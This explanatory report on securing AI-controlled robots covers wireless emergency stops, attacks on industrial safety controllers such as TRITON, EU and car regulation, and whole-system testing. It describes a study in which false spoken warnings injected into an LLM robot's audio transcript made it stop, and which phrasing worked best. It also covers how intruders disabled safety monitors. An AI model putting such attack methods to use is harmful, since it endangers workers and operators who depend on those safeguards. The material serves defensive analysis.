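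The second part is an authenticated wireless stop. The remote proves its identity with a stored key, so anyone in the warehouse, including a visitor, can use it by pressing the button. Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stops* describes a commercial system that links up to five personal devices over about 100 metres and warns the wearer when the connection fails. A thief could steal a remote, so each one needs its own key that the owner can cancel.

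García, Barber and Salichs (2014), in *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System*, say that the emergency system should run independently of the robot's main control. The robot also has to track how many remotes are linked to it and detect whether any has lost its connection. Otherwise, someone could walk into its path holding a remote that no longer works.

The third part, a signed heartbeat, deals with a stop message that never arrives. Several times a second, the remote sends the robot a short authenticated message that means "carry on". If none arrives within a set time, the robot goes to its safe state. Pressing the stop button ends the messages, so an attacker who blocks the radio can stop the robot but cannot keep it moving.

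Each heartbeat must also be recent. A counter lets the robot reject repeated messages but not detect delayed ones, so an attacker who holds back genuine messages could keep the robot moving for a while after the operator presses the stop button. To prevent this, the robot can send a fresh random number that the remote must include in a prompt reply.

A shorter time limit makes the robot stop sooner when it loses the signal, but also causes more needless stops. Suppose the remote sends ten heartbeats a second and ordinary interference destroys 2% of them at random. A robot that stops after three missed heartbeats will stop needlessly about once every three and a half hours. If it waits for five, it will do so about once in a year of continuous work, but at 2 metres a second the distance it travels before it starts to brake will increase from 60 centimetres to a metre. Real interference often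 comes in bursts, which cause more needless stops than this calculation suggests.

No time limit protects against jamming. The operator can only make jamming less rewarding, for example by letting the carts continue at walking pace when their own sensors show a clear aisle. This weakens the emergency stop, because a cart that keeps moving without a heartbeat may keep moving after someone has pressed the button.

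The fourth part is an authenticated restart. Failure-First's *Technical Gap Analysis of ISO and IEC Standards* reports that the 2025 standard for industrial robots requires an emergency stop to lead to a safe state and a manual reset before the robot restarts. The person who resets the machine should stand beside it, because a manager who restarts it through a cloud account cannot be sure that nobody is reaching inside. Resetting machines in person gives an attacker an advantage, because if each of the 40 carts takes three minutes to inspect and restart, recovering from one false alarm takes two hours of work.

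Restarting a machine does not remove the cause of the stop. Failure-First points out that a robot that has learned a dangerous behaviour will still have it after being switched off and on.

### False warnings through the microphone

People also stop robots by shouting at them. If a language model chooses the robot's actions, the shout reaches the model as a line of text, with nothing to prove who spoke.

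Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested how models respond to false warnings that arrive this way. They simulated a household robot whose model received a picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript from the microphone. The model chose one action from a list that included stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The researchers added phrases of one to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the transcript. These phrases ordered the robot to stop or reported a hazard.

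They tested four vision-language models, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, each with seven versions of its standing instructions. One version treated audio as trustworthy, and the other six were meant to resist false warnings. With the five most effective phrases, the averages across the four models were:

| Standing instruction | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
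| Treat audio as trustworthy | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on the registered owner's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and ask a person, but do not stop | 24% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Do not act on audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three consistent signals within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

The last column also counts false alerts to people and turns the robot spent acknowledging a warning instead of working. When told not to act on audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but false warnings disrupted it in 98%. It mostly used up its turn replying that it had noted the warning and would ignore it. Even without an attack, Qwen often stalled, in more than half of trials under some instructions, so the attack did not cause all of this disruption.

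The instruction about the owner's voice did little because a model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript. That would require software that processes the sound itself. The instruction not to act on audio protected against the attack much better, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A robot with that instruction would probably carry on if someone shouted that their hand was caught.

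Part of this trade-off is unavoidable for any rule that uses only the text of a warning, because a true warning and a false one can have exactly the same text. The model needs other evidence to tell them apart. Averaged over all models and instructions, a report of a spill on the floor, which the camera could check, stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials. A report of a fault inside the motor, which a motor temperature reading could have disproved, stopped it in 10.9%.

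Just telling a model to compare warnings with the camera is unreliable. That instruction cut Gemini's stops from 71% to 13% but raised InternVL's from 45% to 71%.

Different warnings in succession usually worked better than one warning repeated. Three different phrases stopped Gemini in 98.3% of trials, compared with 80.0% for one phrase repeated three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent confirmation, although all of them came from one source. They put the advantage of variety over repetition at two to four times, but that is too high for their main comparison, where it ranges from almost nothing to 2.7 times. The finding still exposes a weakness in the rule that requires three signals, because one loudspeaker can produce all three.

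The attack is deception rather than a bypass, because the model evaluates the false warning and acts on it. Steinberg and Gal describe it as turning safety alignment against the robot. That is broadly right, since the attacker relies on the caution that developers want a model to have, and a model that ignored warnings would be immune.

Their own evidence complicates the claim that safety training causes the weakness. They also tested a version of Qwen with the internal features associated with safety alignment removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. The habit of heeding warnings apparently comes from the model's general training in following instructions, which safety training may strengthen. This result comes from only one model, and removing its tendency to refuse requests may not remove everything that safety training taught it about hazards.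 The altered version was not a usable remedy, because it stalled in most trials without any attack and did not respond to real hazards.

These experiments played no sound through loudspeakers and moved no motors, and the four models are weaker than those that could control robots by late 2026. A newer model might weigh the evidence better, but it would still have no proof of who spoke. When the owner's orders came through a separate typed channel, false warnings stopped the robots in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials across all phrases and instructions, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when the owner's orders also came as audio.

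A robot can respond to shouting without shutting down every time. It could pause for a few seconds when anyone calls out, then continue slowly if its own sensors show that nobody is near. Only the physical button or an authenticated remote would cause a full stop that needs a manual reset. An attacker with a loudspeaker could still waste a lot of time, but staff would not have to restart the robot after each false alarm. The button also has to work without the model. Failure-First notes that the industrial standard does not specify what should happen to a spoken stop command when the model is overloaded or stuck.

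### TRITON and later attacks on safety controls

Industrial plants have long used safety controllers as monitors. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the process, and they shut equipment down when, for example, a pressure or temperature leaves its limits. In 2017 intruders put malware called TRITON on such controllers at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The controllers contained no learned model.

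According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had entered the office network through a poorly configured firewall by May and used stolen administrator logins to reach the engineering computers. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week, so the intruders kept their access for another two months. On 4 August six controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days, which cost about $938,000 in revenue.

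The intruders probably did not want the shutdowns. According to a US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed TRITON to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. The indictment names an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and its allegations remain unproven in court. A successful attack would have left the refinery running without protection against dangers such as a furnace fault.

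The controllers' fail-safe design prevented this. Each had several processors that compared their copies of the program, and when the copies failed a validation check in August, the controllers stopped. MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* attributes the discovery of the intrusion to the malware fault that caused this shutdown. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden until a real emergency.

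A physical precaution had also failed. The controllers accepted new programs only when a key switch was turned to "program", but Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some had been running with the switch in that position. The brake-assembly monitor depends on a similar key, so it should sound an alarm and keep the arm slow until the technician turns the key back. The mistaken diagnosis in June is a reason to check the software before restarting after any unexplained stop.

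*TRITON Framework Leveraged at a Second Critical Infrastructure Facility* (Bisson, 2019) reports that intruders using the same tools as in the first TRITON attack spent nearly a year in a second organisation's networks before they reached its safety engineering computer.

In the closest later case, in 2026, intruders reached industrial controllers directly over the internet, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning with other US agencies. At one site they loaded a program that kept the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies found that such changes had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting its operators. These were ordinary controllers, not separate safety controllers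 like those at the refinery. Where one device both runs the process and holds its safety limits, an intruder needs to alter only that device.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes how a group that once defaced operators' screens began manipulating safety controls at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. In August 2026, US agencies issued a separate warning about Siemens controllers. The affected models include dedicated safety controllers, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. But Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together* notes that this warning describes intruders exploring systems and preparing access, not confirmed tampering.

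In response to the Iranian campaign, the agencies advise taking controllers off the open internet and, on Rockwell models, leaving the physical mode switch in the "run" position. A remote intruder cannot turn that switch, but an engineer must then go to the controller to change the program.

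## What laws, standards and tests require

A company can usually ignore the agencies' advice about mode switches without breaking a law. In 2026, after guessing the PIN of its companion robot, the Failure-First project claimed that no rule anywhere specifically requires security testing of the layer between an AI model and the machine it controls. It expected such rules to take about a decade.

If the claim is right, a maker could sell a robot with a badly protected control service and still meet every legal requirement. In Europe, whether a maker could do this depends partly on the date, because the most relevant law starts to apply on 20 January 2027.

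### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and covers most machines with powered moving parts, including robot arms and warehouse carts. Murphy gives the transition period as 42 months in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

One of its requirements is "protection against corruption", meaning unwanted alteration. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate alteration. The machine must also record evidence of any change to its software. A bridge like the one in the Unitree G1, which lets anyone in Wi-Fi range move the robot's legs, would be hard to justify under these rules.

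Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This probably covers forged sensor readings sent over a cable. Whether it covers light shone into a lidar is less clear, because the attacker alters no data inside the machine. A manufacturer might argue that an attack with an automatically aimed laser is not reasonably foreseeable, but that argument would be much weaker for an attack with a lamp.

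The regulation also prohibits a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond its defined task and movement space, which in practice calls for something like a safety monitor. Lawyers may dispute whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a learned controller whose weights never change after sale.

The regulation does not cover cars, aircraft, machines specially designed for police or military use, or many household appliances, so it probably does not cover robot vacuums. Separate EU rules for radio equipment do cover them. Since August 2025, these rules have required internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data.

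Makers can assess most machines themselves, but for some categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes two of these categories, which cover self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A VLA that only chooses an arm's movements would not need this assessment if a simple monitor performs the safety functions. This is sensible because it gives makers a reason to keep the model out of those functions.

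### The standard behind the regulation

The regulation states the required results and leaves the methods to standards. The relevant standard, EN 50742, was in its final vote in early October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. IBF sells compliance software and has followed the drafts closely.

Under EN 50742, a maker first lists the parts whose alteration could defeat a safety function, then uses the machine's exposure, the attacker's abilities and the time available to estimate how likely an attack is. This estimate sets a security level for each safety function, from 0 for a fully isolated network to 3 for a highly probable attack. The measures include strong authentication for safety settings, proof of where commands come from, secure boot, and switching to a safe state when the machine detects altered data.

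IBF's list of interfaces includes networks, service ports and remote connections, but not light, sound or radio signals aimed at a sensor. The draft also excludes the safety of control systems in general, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026), a description by the standards body CENELEC. A maker who follows EN 50742 will therefore probably do more to guard against stolen logins than against light that blinds a lidar.

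### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the act also applies to separately sold components and some remote data processing, so it can cover a manufacturer's cloud service. Cars and medical devices have their own rules.

The Act requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and protection of the integrity of data, commands and programs. Makers must also carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. A companion robot sold with Failure-First's four-digit PIN as its factory setting would almost certainly break these rules. The Act does not cover robots that people build at home for their own use.

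Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A maker must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such an attack. For most products, makers assess conformity themselves, but authorities can investigate products already on sale.

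### The AI Act after its amendment

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the model itself, requiring high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These attacks would include many false sensor readings and backdoors like the one in the fruit-cutting robot.

The European Union changed the law in July, so the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, not in August 2026 as Failure-First expected. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full until then. But factory robot makers will spend about 18 months under the new machinery rules before detailed duties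 on model attacks apply.

### The rules for cars

UN Regulation 155 is the best counterexample to Failure-First's claim. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Japan and many other countries also use it, but the United States does not.

A carmaker must run a security management system that covers development, production and the years after sale. Before a type of vehicle is approved, the carmaker must also test whether the vehicle's security measures work. A government approval authority, or a laboratory acting for it, then tests a sample vehicle to check that the maker has installed the measures it documented. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation signals, malicious updates and attacks through USB or diagnostic ports.

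Many carmakers use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these duties. It sets out how to analyse threats and check defences. One of its methods is penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Both the regulation and the standard apply to a car that has a learned model, though neither was written for such models.

### Industrial standards and official advice

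The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements covering attacks that could affect safety. IEC 62443, a more detailed series of standards for industrial control systems, requires owners to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between them. Its security levels run from 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for skilled attackers with extensive resources. A warehouse might place its carts in a level 3 zone.

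The part of IEC 62443 on product development requires penetration testing. EN 50742 accepts the IEC 62443 series as an alternative to its own method, so some robot makers will commit themselves to penetration testing by choosing IEC 62443. Others may meet the same law without a penetration test.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control, but nobody checks whether companies follow them. The agencies advise keeping people responsible for decisions, giving AI tools as little access to control networks as possible, and not leaving safety decisions to language models.

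| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Authentication of commands | Sensor integrity | The model | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, where safety depends on it | Data yes, physical signals arguably | Limits its actions | Usually the maker |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Yes | Data only | As software | Usually the maker |
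| AI Act, through machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 | Partly | False inputs to the model | Yes | Depends on the machine |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Yes | Forged satellite signals and messages | As vehicle software | Government authority |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary | Where safety depends on it | Little on deliberate deception | No | Maker or installer |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary | Yes | Data only | No | Maker, or a certifier it hires |
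| Guidance of December 2025 | Advice | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Nobody |

Regulation 155 requires security tests of driverless cars, which are AI-controlled machines, so Failure-First's claim, taken literally, is true only if rules that don't mention AI are excluded. The claim is much closer to the truth for robots, since no EU law in the table explicitly requires a penetration test of a robot's control plane.

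The forecast of a decade is weak because it relies on a single earlier case, in which 9.2 years passed between the discovery of adversarial images and the first US government framework to address them. The EU adopted its rules against corrupted machinery in June 2023, almost three years before Failure-First named its kind of attack.

### What makers object to

*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), signed by the European machine-tool association CECIMO and other industry groups, asks for the provisions to be delayed until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. It puts the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, a basic design that several products share. The itemised costs total €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays six full-time employees for two years.

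A cost of €1.33 million is a heavy burden for a small maker, because it comes to €26,600 per machine over 50 machines, compared with €1,330 over 1,000. The figures are the industry's own, and CECIMO does not explain how it collected them. It also estimates that duplicated requirements could cost some manufacturers €5 million, but it calls 70% of those costs "generic and unavoidable", so a delay would postpone that share without removing it.

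The complaint about timing is stronger. CENELEC began work on EN 50742 only in the summer of 2024. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), in April 2026 it was aiming to publish the standard in October, which would give makers about three months before the law applies. Without a standard, a maker could start on unique passwords but could not be sure which evidence an inspector would accept. For some high-risk categories, makers must also pay a notified body if there is no suitable standard.

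Makers must also comply with two overlapping laws that start to apply less than 11 months apart. A single machine may contain more than 100 digital components, each needing a software inventory and a way to handle flaws. To spare makers from doing this work twice, the Commission should let evidence prepared for one law count towards the other wherever the requirements match.

The European trade-union confederation ETUC opposed any delay. According to IBF, it argued that makers have known about the hazards of remote access since the 2006 directive, and that companies that have not prepared would not use extra time to do so. The second claim is too harsh on firms that were waiting for a standard. In April the Commission expected no delay, and the July amendment left the date unchanged.

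### What researchers test

Research gives makers more help with some parts of a robot than others. Liu and colleagues classified 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies that they had collected by 15 August 2026. A study can count towards several parts:

| Part of the system | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and skills | 29 | 46 |
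| Execution and stopping | 5 | 18 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory, worked examples and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Three-quarters of the defence studies deal with actions, which suits engineers who want a final check before commands reach the motors. Such a check can miss a false entry in a robot's memory that affects its choices for months. Few studies help engineers protect that memory or decide which other robots to trust.

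These counts do not measure risk, as Liu and colleagues warn, partly because vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a popular subject and attacks on images are relatively easy to measure. The Robotic Hacking Community's database gives a different impression, since attackers could exploit most of its recorded flaws over a network or from nearby.

Failure-First also claims that no safety benchmark for AI-controlled robots covers the layer around the model. The four benchmarks it names, including HarmBench, test chatbots, so they are poor evidence for a claim about robots. But Liu and colleagues' proposal for a unified benchmark partly supports the claim. It includes false sensor data, poisoned memory and messages between robots, but its minimum list leaves out stolen logins, malicious updates and attacks on middleware.

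### Why a refusal rate is not a safety rate

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It says nothing about attackers who make no request. Suppose a fraction *q* of attackers try to persuade the model, which refuses at rate *r*, and a request it accepts leads to physical harm with probability *e*. The other attackers use logins, networks or sensors and succeed with probability *s*. The overall success rate is then

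*q* · (1 − *r*) · *e* + (1 − *q*) · *s*

The two Google models refused 82% and 99.5% of robot jailbreaks. With the invented values *q* = 0.5, *e* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.3, switching from the weaker model to the stronger one would lower the attackers' overall success rate from 18.6% to 15.1%. Keeping the weaker model and halving *s* would lower it to 11.1%. The real gain from more refusals could be smaller still, because an attacker the model refuses can try the PIN next.

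The rate can also mislead in the other direction, because a model scores 100% if it refuses everything, even a harmless task such as carrying a pan, on the grounds that pans are sometimes hot. Feng and colleagues therefore call for closed-loop tests, in which the machine acts and then has to respond to the resulting changes in its surroundings.

### Testing the whole machine

A whole-system test of the warehouse cart would begin with a normal day's deliveries, to measure how well the cart works when nobody attacks it. Testers would then try to cause a collision, a theft or a stoppage during the same deliveries. One team could start in the car park with a radio, another with a shift manager's account and a third in the aisle with a lamp. A fourth could control the model's computer from the start, so that the test does not depend on whether anyone can break into it.

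The testers should record each stage separately. For example, they might take over the account in every attempt but never get the cart above its speed limit, which would mean that the login needs repair and the monitor works. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting successful attacks, the attacker's access and effort, delays, and recovery. They also want to know how independent a defence is, because the same attack may deceive both a model and a second model that checks it.

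One suggested approach is to test first in simulation, then with realistic sensors, and then on a real robot. Tests on the real robot need low speeds, soft targets, a safety cage and a separate emergency stop. In tests of the cart, a foam dummy could stand in for the worker.

If *n* independent test runs produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three hundred clean runs rule out only rates above about 1%, and showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. This calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. An intruder looks for attacks that the testers missed, so the owner needs an argument about the design as well as a count of clean runs.

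### An assurance case for the brake-assembly arm

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It connects a claim to the reasons for believing it and the evidence for those reasons. A good assurance case, unlike a certificate, also records what could still prove it wrong.

For the arm that fits parts into car brakes, the main claim could be that it will not strike the worker, even if an intruder controls the VLA, the cloud account and the main computer. That claim rests on four smaller ones:

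| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes through the monitor | It is on the only cable, and the motor circuits reject unauthenticated commands | Wiring inspection, and an attempt by testers with root access to the main computer to get round it | A forgotten debug port on a motor circuit |
| An intruder cannot change the limits | The monitor has no network connection, and changes need a key at the arm | Attempted changes from every connected computer, and a record of each use of the key | A technician who raises the limits to speed up production |
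| The monitor detects the worker | The scanner and floor mat work differently, and the monitor uses the shorter distance | Tests with a dazzled scanner and with a disabled mat | Someone reaching in from off the mat while the scanner is blinded |
| The arm stops in time | The limits allow for braking and a walking worker | Regular braking tests with the longest part | Worn brakes, or a worker who stumbles forwards |

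The company can measure some of these doubts. The design assumes the worker approaches at 1.6 metres a second. Someone who stumbles towards the arm at 2.5 metres a second would need 1.05 metres of clearance instead of 0.78 when the arm is moving at full speed. The company could enlarge the outer zone, fit a barrier or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, the case should record who made that decision and why.

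The table omits the VLA's refusal rate because the main claim already assumes that an intruder controls the model. The owner can therefore install a new VLA without rewriting most of the case, as long as the monitor, the tools and the work stay the same. This does not apply to a longer gripper, because it changes the distance between the arm and the worker. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and needs extra guards can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.
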